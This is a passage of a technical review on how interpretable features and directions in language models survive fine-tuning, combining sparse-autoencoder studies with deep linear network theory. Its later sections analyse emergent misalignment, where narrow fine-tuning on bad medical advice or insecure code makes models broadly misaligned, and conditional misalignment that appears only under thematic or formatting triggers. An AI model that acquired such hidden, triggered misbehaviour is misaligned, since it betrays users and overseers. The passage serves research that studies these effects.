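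For example, suppose a dictionary contains the toy truth direction (0.6, 0.8) and the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). With $k = 2$, it can rebuild the activation (4, 4) as 5 times the truth direction plus 1 times (1, 0).

There are two main ways to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. One is to apply the original model's dictionary to the fine-tuned model and see how well it reconstructs the activations. The other is to train a second dictionary on the fine-tuned model and look for a counterpart to each original feature.

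### Applying the old dictionary to the new model

Tsatsos describes an early test of the first method, from 2024, in which Kissane and colleagues trained a dictionary on the base version of Mistral-7B and used its reconstructions in place of the chat model's activations at one layer. This preserved 98.85 percent of the chat model's performance at predicting the next word, compared with 99.01 percent for a dictionary trained on the chat model. A dictionary trained on the base version of Gemma v1 2B, however, reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

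The Mistral score is barely affected by the loss of rare features. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, losing it would lower the score by only about 0.01 points, even if the model's predictions failed completely on those tokens.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three layers each. Their dictionaries had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at a time. On chat data from the chat models, the base dictionaries left 7 to 8 percent more of the variance unexplained than on ordinary text from the base models. Switching to chat data added about 5 percent, and switching to the chat models, which reflects the effect of fine-tuning, added only 2 to 3 percent. Both increases were very small for the Qwen dictionaries, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already been trained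 on a lot of conversation.

Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9, which made up 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer. At these tokens, the number of features active in both the base and chat models, divided by the number active in either, was only 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, between 18 and 67 would be shared. Galichin and colleagues call this "feature drift" and conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features in new contexts. In a case study, features that had come to fire on harmful requests could be used to control refusals.

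Their "drift" is a change in firing, because a fixed dictionary can't register a change in direction. If the toy truth direction rotates from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), an activation of length 5 along it moves from (3, 4) to (4, 3). The old dictionary can still rebuild this perfectly:

$$(4, 3) = 3.75 \times (0.6, 0.8) + 1.75 \times (1, 0)$$

After fine-tuning, the truth feature fires less strongly and a previously silent feature fires too. The 16-degree rotation appears only as this change in firing. A dictionary with 65,536 directions for Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions can combine features in many such ways, so it can reconstruct activations well even after considerable rotation. Small shifts in the activations can also change which features near the cut-off of 100 are active. It would help to know how much the active features overlap for two activations within one model that differ as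 much as those before and after fine-tuning.

Reconstruction can also get worse without much damage to individual features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studies models over successive generations of training on their own output. In Gemma, the old dictionary's reconstructions got much worse over the generations, but its features did not become correspondingly worse for reading concepts. The decline in reconstruction was clearest at the middle layer, while the late layer fluctuated without a trend.

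### A small group of features that moved

The old dictionary is better suited to finding which features activate differently after fine-tuning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*SAE as a Crystal Ball*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 worked mathematics problems, and applied the same dictionary at layer 25 before and after fine-tuning. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25 percent of the total change. Setting the most changed features to zero quickly reduced accuracy on other mathematics problems, while zeroing random features did little harm.

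This supports the idea that fine-tuning moves specific features, although three quarters of the change lay outside the top 100 features. Also, a feature that fires strongly on mathematics can change a lot simply because its values are large, while most random features hardly fire on mathematics. A fairer control would be to zero features that were equally active but had changed little.

The researchers also put worked solutions in the original model's prompt and measured which features changed most. Of the 100 features that changed most in training, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most with this prompt. Much of the change in training was therefore in features that the model could already use differently without training. It is unclear whether these features are narrow, since mathematical reasoning covers many kinds of problem.

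### Training a second dictionary

*Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (Horn and Elliott, 2024), an early study of the second kind, found that very few features survived. Horn and Elliott trained a one-layer language model on equal amounts of English and Python, then fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and another on short English stories. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 features for each model. They counted a feature as persisting if its activations had a correlation above 0.8 with those of some feature in the fine-tuned model, measured over 3 million tokens. Of the original features, 959, or about 6 percent, persisted into either fine-tuned model.

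Horn and Elliott later merged the two fine-tuned models. Among the features that survived both Lua training and the merger, 20 percent tracked punctuation and 5 percent tracked indentation and line breaks. Most of the surviving features were related to code. A feature for assigning a value to a variable survived in every model, including the one fine-tuned on stories, where it had little further use. A feature for Python's exception handling disappeared in the Lua model, where its closest match had a correlation of only 0.41. The assignment feature is the broader of the two because assignment occurs in both Python and Lua, but two hand-picked features can't establish that broader features generally survive better.

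In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) took existing dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and continued training them on a version of the model adapted to process images. Each feature keeps its index, so its direction can be compared before and after without searching for a match. Dictionaries retrained on text tokens stayed closely aligned with the originals at every layer, while those retrained on image tokens rotated a good deal in the early layers. The researchers classed about 5 percent of features as adapted because they were in the quarter with the largest rotations and also fired on images. This percentage depends on the thresholds they chose.

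This method can make rare features look more stable than they are. The reconstruction error changes a feature's direction only when the feature fires. A feature that never fires during retraining therefore keeps its old direction, even if the model now represents the concept along a different one.

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for both models together. Earlier work with crosscoders found some concepts with no direction in the base model, but the sparsity requirement can create artifacts in such results. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove these artifacts.

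### Two dictionaries for one unchanged model

A feature may survive fine-tuning and still have no match in the second dictionary, because two dictionaries can learn different features even from the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder rows or decoder columns, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. By this rule, two dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

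Other dictionaries have much more in common. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had a counterpart in about 75 percent of the others on average. Many features appeared in nearly every dictionary, while a smaller group appeared in almost none. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of features were stable when 64 were active at a time, 56 percent when 128 were active, and almost none when 256 were active.

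One can correct for this with the match rate between two dictionaries for the original model. If failures caused by the seed and by fine-tuning are independent,

$$\text{share surviving} \approx \frac{\text{match rate between the two models}}{\text{match rate within the original model}}$$

If 30 percent of features match across fine-tuning and 42 percent match between two dictionaries for the original model, about 71 percent (30/42) have survived. Horn and Elliott's 6 percent would still be low after this correction, implying 14 percent survival with a baseline of 42 percent and 7 percent with a baseline of 90 percent. Their dictionaries also penalise total activation, an older design that Paulo and Belrose found more consistent across seeds than TopK. Fine-tuning therefore probably caused most of the loss, at least in one-layer models trained heavily on new material.

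Features can also fail to match even when the information they carry remains. Suppose one dictionary describes a three-dimensional region of activation space with the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same space, but no cosine between them exceeds 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found this kind of pattern in GPT-2, where unstable features rarely reappeared individually from one seed to the next but together spanned much the same subspace.

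*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives four conditions under which two dictionaries should converge on the same features as their training data grow. One is that the best dictionary is unique, apart from the order of its entries. If several sets of axes describe a region equally well, more data won't determine which set a dictionary learns, so the fine-tuned model's dictionary may have different features there even if the region itself hasn't changed.

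### Why specific features are harder to match

The unstable features in GPT-2 fired on an average of 0.18 percent of tokens, and the stable ones on 0.44 percent. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface forms. Automatically written explanations contained the word "substring" for 38.9 percent of unstable features and 11.3 percent of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4.1 percent of unstable features and 32.0 percent of stable ones. Stable features ranged from single words to concepts that a text can express in many ways.

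A study that matched features before and after fine-tuning would therefore find that fewer specific features survived than general ones, even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Test-retest noise likewise makes narrow directions look less stable than broad ones.

It is less certain how much frequency itself matters. In *Position* (2025), which uses artificial data with known features, frequent features matched better between runs, and dictionaries learned the rarest inconsistently or not at all. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. The most frequent features were in all nine of their dictionaries and the rarest in only one, but many features without a counterpart fired more often than shared ones. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, frequency alone predicted stability with an AUC of 0.610, not far above guessing, while six statistics together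 reached 0.869.

A feature's importance doesn't reliably predict its stability either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features harmed reconstruction more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in seven of ten models, the 50 most important features were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. Across all features, the rank correlation between importance and reproducibility was only 0.11 to 0.19.

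How often a feature fires is also a poor measure of how general it is. A feature for commas fires often but has a very specific meaning, while a feature for deception may fire rarely and still apply to any subject. Sorting features by how often they fire therefore does not test whether general directions survive fine-tuning better than narrow ones.

### Survival sorted by breadth and by frequency

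None of these fine-tuning studies compares the survival of broad and narrow features. The closest evidence comes from pretraining. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features by their firing patterns. They divided the features at step 1,000, about 1 percent of the way through training, into quarters by a measure of how widely each one fired. In Pythia-160M, 43 percent of the broadest quarter survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6 percent of the narrowest. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38 and 0.4 percent.

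The 72-fold difference in the smaller model exaggerates the advantage of broad features at any one step, because a feature had to match at each of five successive comparisons to survive. If the match rate $p$ is constant, the share surviving is $p^5$, so the 43 percent survival of broad features implies a match rate of 0.84, and the 0.6 percent survival of narrow features implies 0.36. Broad features were therefore only about 2.4 times as likely to match at each comparison. If two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint shared only 36 percent of their narrow features, seed dependence alone would produce the 0.6 percent. Training extra dictionaries at one checkpoint and matching them within each quarter would show how much of the gap comes from seed dependence.

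A broad feature can keep responding to the same texts while its direction changes almost completely. At step 1,000, even the most persistent features had directions with almost no similarity to their final ones, although their firing patterns already resembled the final patterns. Replacing their directions in the final Pythia-160M dictionaries with the early ones raised the prediction loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features (0.90).

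By contrast, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* that rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones. Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. After they removed the smallest 30 percent of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76.0 percent of the rarest fifth of features still had a match, compared with 14.6 percent of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that frequent features are more vulnerable because they depend on weights that many features share.

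Dictionaries trained with different seeds on the same model matched on only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features, while dictionaries for the original and lightly pruned models matched on 50 to 80 percent. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the effects of pruning are well above the noise, but changing the model should not make two dictionaries agree better. They used seed 0 as the reference when comparing the original and pruned models, so the two dictionaries probably began from the same random directions. A rare feature receives few updates in training and may stay near its starting point, in which case it would match regardless of how pruning changed the model. Paulo and Belrose give a similar warning about Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries that all started from the same seed.

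A fair test would involve training several dictionaries with different seeds on both the original and the fine-tuned model, and computing the baseline match rate separately for broad and narrow features. Suppose that 90 percent of broad features match between dictionaries trained on the original model and 81 percent match across fine-tuning, while the figures for narrow features are 40 and 36 percent. Fine-tuning then reduces the match rate by a tenth in both groups, although comparing only the 81 and 36 percent would suggest that narrow features shift far more.

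## Networks simple enough to solve exactly

In the Pythia models, broad dictionary features survived pretraining far better than narrow ones, and in OLMo, usable persona vectors appeared almost at the start of pretraining. Language models are too complicated for anyone to calculate why. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network so simple that a formula gives its whole course of learning. The network usually learns broad distinctions before fine ones. The same equations can show whether a direction learned early is also harder to disturb later.

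### Four items and seven properties

The network takes an item as input and predicts its properties:

$$\hat y = W^2 W^1 x$$

The input $x$ has a 1 in the item's position and 0 elsewhere. The matrix $W^1$ turns it into a hidden activation, and $W^2$ turns that into a list of predicted properties. This is a deep linear network because it has more than one layer of weights and no nonlinear step between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but two layers learn it differently.

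Saxe and colleagues simulated such a network on the following table, multiplied by a constant:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits a table into simpler tables called modes, which add up to the original. Each mode consists of a pattern over items $v$, a pattern over properties $u$, and a number $s$, the singular value, which measures how much of the table the mode accounts for:

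$$Y = \sum_{\alpha} s_\alpha\, u^\alpha v^{\alpha\top}$$

To find the modes here, count the properties that each pair of items shares. An item shares all three of its properties with itself, two with the other item in its branch, and one with each item in the other branch:

$$Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 3&2&1&1\\ 2&3&1&1\\ 1&1&3&2\\ 1&1&2&3 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the eigenvalue 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants, has 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The patterns (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which separate canary from salmon and oak from rose, both have 3 − 2 = 1. The singular values are the square roots of these eigenvalues, 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1. In the rest of this section, the four patterns are called the shared mode,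 the branch mode and the two item modes.

### The learning curve of one mode

Training starts from small random weights and reduces the squared error in small steps. Each mode then grows almost independently of the others. Let $b$ be its strength in the first layer and $c$ its strength in the second. The network reproduces the mode with strength $a = bc$, and the target is $s$. Gradient descent gives

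$$\tau\frac{db}{dt} = c\,(s - bc), \qquad \tau\frac{dc}{dt} = b\,(s - bc)$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Each layer's strength grows in proportion to the other's. If both start small, they stay roughly equal, and the product rule gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

At first $a$ is tiny and grows exponentially at the rate $2s/\tau$. It levels off as it approaches $s$, so the curve is S-shaped. Integrating from a starting strength $a_0$ to $s/2$ gives the time to half strength:

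$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s - a_0}{a_0}$$

With a starting strength of 0.001, the times in units of $\tau$ are:

| Mode | Singular value | Logarithm | Half strength, two layers | Half strength, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2.65 | 7.88 | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| Branch | 1.73 | 7.46 | 2.15 | 0.69 |
| Item | 1 | 6.91 | 3.45 | 0.69 |

The logarithm hardly varies, so the order of learning comes almost entirely from dividing by $2s$. In a network with one layer, the equation is $\tau\,da/dt = s - a$, so every mode covers half the distance to its final value in ln 2, or about 0.69, time constants, whatever its singular value. Coarse-to-fine learning therefore needs depth as well as structured data. In earlier simulations, a nonlinear network had shown the same progression, separating animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally individual items.

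Partway through training, the network makes errors that it did not make at the start. Its score for "salmon flies" is $(f_1 + f_2)/4 - f_3/2$, where $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the learned fractions of the shared, branch and canary–salmon modes. After 2.6 time constants, the branch mode is at 82 percent and the canary–salmon mode is at 15 percent, so the score is 0.38. The correct score is zero, which the network reaches once the canary–salmon mode has grown. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's belief that worms have bones.

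This temporary overgeneralisation resembles the general solution in the medical-advice experiment, but more training leads this network to separate salmon from canary, whereas it took the narrow medical models back to broad misbehaviour. The table contains evidence that salmon don't fly, but the bad medical answers contain no examples from other subjects, so no finer mode could grow from them.

### When breadth gives a larger singular value

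Suppose the table has $g$ properties shared by all four items, $m$ for each branch and $n$ for each item. The eigenvalues become

$$4g + 2m + n, \qquad 2m + n, \qquad n, \qquad n$$

Both branch and item properties strengthen the branch mode, so it is always stronger than the item modes here, but the difference can be small. With ten properties per item instead of one, the eigenvalues are 16, 12, 10 and 10, and the modes reach half strength at nearly the same time, after 1.04, 1.18 and 1.27 time constants.

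Saxe and colleagues prove a more general version for items at the ends of a branching tree. Each property starts at the root with a value of 1 or −1 and has a small chance of flipping along every branch. The singular values then fall with each level of the tree. If each node has many branches, the time to learn a level is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{M/\Delta}$$

where $M$ is the number of nodes at that level and $\Delta$ is the extra similarity between items that first separate there rather than one level higher. With ten branches per node and equal values of $\Delta$, each level takes about 3.2 times as long as the one above it.

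A network can also learn narrow distinctions before general ones. Suppose canary and salmon have opposite values, 1 and −1, on three extra properties that don't apply to plants, and oak and rose differ in the same way on three others. The similarity between canary and salmon falls from 2 to −1. The item eigenvalues rise to 7, while the branch eigenvalue stays at 3, so the network learns to tell canary from salmon before it learns to tell animals from plants. Saxe and colleagues use negative similarities like this to explain why people often learn the name "bird" before "animal".

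A narrow category can make up for having few members by having many properties. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ properties, hidden among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties. If its properties occur with probability $p$ inside the category and $q$ elsewhere, how well the network learns it depends only on

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}$$

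and the network does not learn the category at all unless $C$ exceeds 1. With $p$ at 0.6 and $q$ at 0.2, the first factor is 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties has a $C$ of 1.26. Halving the number of items lowers it to 0.63, below the threshold, but doubling the number of shared properties restores it. A direction for one illness could be learnable in the same way, if enough goes with that illness.

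### The extension to next-token prediction

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) apply the theory to language models in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. They build a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, which is the text that comes before a word. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training data and 0 otherwise, and the column's average is then subtracted from each entry. They assume the model can give every word and every context whatever vector fits best, so its outputs are the product of two freely trained matrices, as in the deep linear network. With squared error, the model learns each mode of the table after a time proportional to $1/s$.

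Language models are trained with cross-entropy instead, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis have no such proof for that loss. In their simulations with it, the modes that end up largest still start growing first.

They also trained a two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By epoch 20 it distinguished contexts that fit any animal from contexts that fit any plant. It learned finer classes, such as organisms that live in water or reproduce with pollen, between epochs 40 and 200. The sentences came from a small hand-made table with a clear hierarchy, so this shows that a transformer can learn broad classes before finer ones, but not that ordinary text has the same structure.

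In another of their examples, frequency outweighs breadth. Two common classes each have ten times as many examples as either of two rare ones. The distinction between the common classes has a singular value of √10, or 3.16. The distinction between common and rare has √5.5, or 2.35, and the one between the two rare classes has 1. The common–rare distinction is the broadest, since it divides all four classes, but its singular value is only the second largest. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits with 100 examples of each common class and 10 of each rare one. At step 13 it separated the common classes but misclassified the rare ones. By step 55 it confused only the rare classes with each other, and by step 60 it made no errors.

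Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied more realistic text, taking 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from each of two collections, children's stories and Wikipedia articles. Individual modes usually didn't match recognisable concepts, but groups of words with the same signs on the five to seven strongest modes formed categories such as past-tense verbs, months and proper names. A concept such as misalignment might likewise combine several modes of different strengths. If so, no one singular value would determine when a model learns it.

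The theory also assumes at least as many embedding dimensions as words, but practical language models have far fewer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that a model with fewer dimensions keeps only the strongest modes, and a preliminary test with squared error on artificial data supports this. Weak distinctions would then be missing from the model rather than fragile.

### How far new data can turn a direction

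The order of learning doesn't determine what happens when the data change. The following calculation is not from Saxe and colleagues. It applies the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result in linear algebra, to their four items. Let $E$ be the change in the similarity matrix and $\|E\|$ its size, meaning the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The angle $\theta$ between an old eigenvector and the new one satisfies

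$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\,\|E\|}{\text{gap}}$$

where the gap is the distance from the old eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour. The branch mode has an eigenvalue of 3, and the nearest other eigenvalue is 1, so the gap is 2. If $\|E\|$ is 0.2, then sin θ is at most 0.2, and the branch direction turns by at most 11.5 degrees. For the shared mode the gap is 4 and the limit 5.7 degrees.

The two item modes have equal eigenvalues, so the gap between them is zero and the formula gives no limit on how far either direction can rotate. Their shared eigenvalue is still 2 away from the branch eigenvalue, so the plane containing both modes can tilt by at most 11.5 degrees, but the item directions can rotate freely within that plane.

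Two small additions to the table, both with $\|E\|$ equal to 0.2, show the difference:

| New property | Shared direction | Branch direction | Item directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary only, strength 0.45 | 1° | 2° | 0° to 2° |
| Canary and oak, strength 0.32 | 1° | 0° | 45° |

Adding a property shared by canary and oak replaces the direction "canary versus salmon" with "canary and oak versus salmon and rose". A property a hundredth as strong would turn the item directions just as far, because any difference between their eigenvalues, however small, determines a new pair of axes. Adding a property to canary alone barely moves them, so equal eigenvalues allow a large rotation but don't guarantee one.

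This argument covers only directions found by decomposition, such as principal components. A direction can also be defined from labelled examples, for instance by subtracting salmon's list of properties from canary's. That difference has length 1.41. The property shared by canary and oak adds 0.32 at right angles to it, which turns it by 12.6 degrees instead of 45. The broader difference, between the average animal and the average plant, has length 1.73, so a perpendicular change of the same size would turn it by 10.3 degrees. Neither angle depends on the eigenvalue gap, and the broad direction's advantage shrinks to about two degrees.

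The truth, refusal and persona directions in the experiments all come from labelled examples, so the gap can't explain their stability or drift. It is more relevant to the principal components of role vectors. The calculation also compares only the solutions for the old and new data, and fine-tuning may stop long before it reaches the new solution.

### What pretraining passes on to fine-tuning

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study a diagonal linear network, in which each input feature has its own weights in both layers and never mixes with other features. They pretrain the network on one task, reset the second-layer weights, and fine-tune it on another task. When there are too few fine-tuning examples, many solutions fit them. They prove that fine-tuning ends at the one with the smallest total penalty, and that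 the penalty on each feature can depend on how strong pretraining made that feature.

In one limiting case the penalty on a feature is its new coefficient squared, divided by its strength after pretraining. Suppose two features have strengths of 4 and 1, and the fine-tuning data require only that their new coefficients add up to 1. The network divides the work 0.8 to 0.2, with a penalty of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. An even split would cost 0.31. Other initial weights lead to other penalties:

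| What fine-tuning favours | Penalty on each feature | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Features that were strong after pretraining | Coefficient squared ÷ pretrained strength | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Many small coefficients, whatever the pretraining | Coefficient squared | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Few active features, whatever the pretraining | Size of the coefficient | No preference |

Anguita and colleagues show that a network can't combine the strongest form of reuse with the strongest preference for few features, though it can have some of each. The outcome depends on the overall size of the initial weights, the balance between layers and the value to which the second layer is reset. When the initial weights are small and equally balanced (an overall scale of 0.001) and the second layer is reset to zero, their formula gives a coefficient of 3.16 a penalty of 0.74 if pretraining gave the feature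 the same strength. The penalty rises to 11.2, about 15 times as much, if pretraining left the feature at zero.

The initial weights also affected fine-tuning in larger networks. An image classifier learned 98 of the 100 classes in a standard dataset during pretraining and the other two during fine-tuning, with 50 random choices of the two. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although neighbouring settings did not always rank as predicted. In the settings that performed well, the final layer used fewer dimensions after fine-tuning than before, and it had already used nearly all of them. A one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, learned new values more easily when they shared prime factors with the ones from pretraining.

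The theory gives a reason why fine-tuning might lead to a general solution. If pretraining leaves the feature for "bad advice" stronger than the one for "bad advice, but only on medicine", and the network reuses its features, most of the change will go into the general feature. This depends on the feature's strength rather than its generality, so if the narrow feature were stronger after pretraining, most of the change would go into that one instead.

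The theory can't predict how a feature's direction will drift, because each feature in a diagonal network has its own fixed coordinate. Fine-tuning changes how strongly the network uses a feature but can't rotate its direction. Resetting the second layer is also unlike ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, which keeps the trained output weights.

### Learned first, larger and harder to move

In the four-item network, each of three claims about a broad direction can be true without the others: the network learns it first, it is larger, and it is harder to move. These theories make the three claims easy to confuse.

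A smaller mode can be learned before a larger one if it starts out stronger. An item mode that begins at 0.0133 instead of 0.001 reaches half strength at 2.15 time constants, the same time as the branch mode. If it begins higher still, it reaches half strength before the branch mode does. Fine-tuning always begins with some modes ahead of others. Saxe and colleagues warn that their formula does not describe a network that already has substantial knowledge, because its layers may be unequal and its modes may interact. The coarse-to-fine order therefore applies more naturally to pretraining than to fine-tuning.

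A larger mode can have a shorter difference of means. In the trained network, an item's hidden position along a mode's axis is $\sqrt{s}\,v$. The average animal and the average plant are 1.32 apart, while canary and salmon are 1.41 apart. The branch mode has the larger singular value because it accounts for variation among all four items. A push of length 1 along the branch axis changes the predicted properties by 1.32, while the same push along an item axis changes them by 1. This resembles the medical-advice result, in which the general solution needed a shorter vector.

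The hidden axes are determined only up to a rotation. Two networks that start from different small random weights learn nearly the same distances between items but place the items along different directions. With large random weights, even the distances differ. The theory therefore doesn't predict that networks trained separately from scratch will represent a broad concept with the same vector.

A gap between a direction's eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue protects the direction from change, whether it is broad or narrow. If we add one property shared by canary and oak and another shared by salmon and rose, as if one pair were wild and the other farmed, the eigenvalues become 9, 3, 3 and 1. The animal–plant and wild–farmed distinctions both divide all four items and have equal eigenvalues, so a tiny change in the data can mix them. The weakest direction, with eigenvalue 1, has a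 gap of 2 and is better protected than either.

A larger mode can also be easier to erase. Suppose the trained network continues on data in which no item has any properties. The target $s$ is now zero, and the learning equation becomes $\tau\,da/dt = -2a^2$. Starting from strength $a_0$, the mode follows

$$a(t) = \frac{a_0}{1 + 2a_0t/\tau}$$

and falls to half strength after $\tau/(2a_0)$. The shared mode takes 0.19 time constants, the branch mode 0.29 and the item modes 0.50. The strongest mode produces the largest error on the new data, and its larger weights pass more of that error back through both layers. If training instead continues on the original table after a small disturbance to a mode's strength, the branch mode makes up half of the loss in 0.20 time constants and an item mode in 0.35. A large mode therefore changes quickly in either direction, depending on the data.

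Broad directions are also exposed to more of the training data. Continued training on new facts about canaries alone changes the output weights along the branch axis, because canaries have a position on it, but leaves the oak–rose axis unchanged, because their position there is zero. Borobia and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why pruning damaged frequent features more than rarer ones.

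## Proposed explanations tested against the cases

In the four-item network, a strong broad mode can recover faster than a narrow one or disappear faster, depending on the data that follow. Breadth alone therefore predicts little, and any explanation must depend on something that tends to accompany it. The candidates are the difficulty of learning a condition, averaging over many narrow directions, support from pretraining, the absence of training pressure, and the way researchers measure directions. Some of these explain why training arrives at a general solution, and others explain why an existing direction stays in place. The medical-advice experiment mostly provides evidence about how training reaches a general solution, while the studies of truthfulness, refusal and harmful requests concern whether existing directions persist.

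### The cost of a condition

In the discussion under the medical-advice report, Turner argued that "give bad advice" fits the medical examples better than "if the question is medical, give bad advice", because the second rule includes a test (which the commenters called a gate) that can go wrong.

Suppose the unconditional rule gives each token of a bad answer a probability of 0.6. The loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.511. A conditional rule that is 95 percent sure the question is medical mixes this 0.6 with the token's probability in a normal answer, say 0.01:

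$$-\ln(0.95\times 0.6+0.05\times 0.01)=0.561$$

Turner was more concerned with outright failures. If the gate works perfectly on 49 examples and stays shut on the fiftieth, the loss on that example is −ln 0.01, or 4.605, and the average loss rises by 0.082. Complete failure on 2 percent of examples raises the average loss more than slightly lower probabilities on all of them, because the loss climbs steeply as a probability approaches zero.

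Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, doubted that the gate would fail. He said models recognise medical questions easily and could treat doubtful cases as medical, which would not make them want to invite Hitler to dinner. Another commenter replied that the gate only has to be uncertain, not wrong. A question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, and it may be unclear whether dental questions should also get bad advice. A model that gives bad advice on everything avoids this uncertainty. Treating doubtful cases as medical would also have incurred a high penalty in the experiment, because GPT-4o had written the texts on other subjects to be as similar in structure to the medical ones as possible.

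If this reply is right, a narrow model should become less confident in its bad answers as questions look less medical, while a general model should not. This prediction is untested. With the numbers above, the narrow model's loss is 0.521 on a question that the gate rates as 99 percent medical and 1.011 on one it rates as 60 percent medical. The general model's loss is 0.511 on both. If the narrow model's disadvantage were just as large on plainly medical questions as on borderline ones, uncertainty about the subject could not be the cause.

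The extra loss also depends on whether the gate's uncertainty persists through the answer. If its confidence is only 95 percent at every token, a 100-token answer adds 5.0 to the loss. If the uncertainty is about the answer as a whole, the total extra loss is at most −ln 0.95, or 0.051. During training the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the training answer, which soon show that the answer is bad. The bad medical answers were subtle, so this may take longer for them, but the true extra loss could still be far below 5.0.

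A simple gate also can't account for the reversion. Suppose the gate's openness is $\sigma(b+wm)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $m$ is 1 for medical texts and 0 for others. With $b=-5$ and $w=8$, the gate is 95 percent open on medical texts and 0.7 percent open on others. Without the penalty, training on medical examples raises $b$ and $w$ by equal amounts. When the gate is 99 percent open on medical texts, which removes about four fifths of its extra loss, it is still only 1.5 percent open on others, and little loss remains to open it further. This toy model would stay narrow for a long time, but the real models became broadly misaligned, so something else must also favour the general solution.

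### When the data contain a contrast

If training disfavors conditions only because the data don't require them, adding contrasting examples should make it favor them. Suppose a share $c$ of the examples are benign, and the unconditional rule gives their tokens a probability of 0.01. Its average loss is $0.511+4.094c$. The conditional rule's loss stays at 0.561 if it assigns the same probability to the tokens in both kinds of example. The conditional rule therefore has the lower loss once $c$ exceeds 0.012, or about one benign example in 80.

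Models do learn conditional rules from mixed data without a KL penalty, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave them 1.4 to 8.7 percent of the time on three versions of those questions with a fishing or maritime theme. In another test, the training data were 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary chat. The rate of misaligned answers to general questions stayed below 0.4 percent, except when a system prompt asked for answers formatted like the code examples, which raised it to 25.0 percent.

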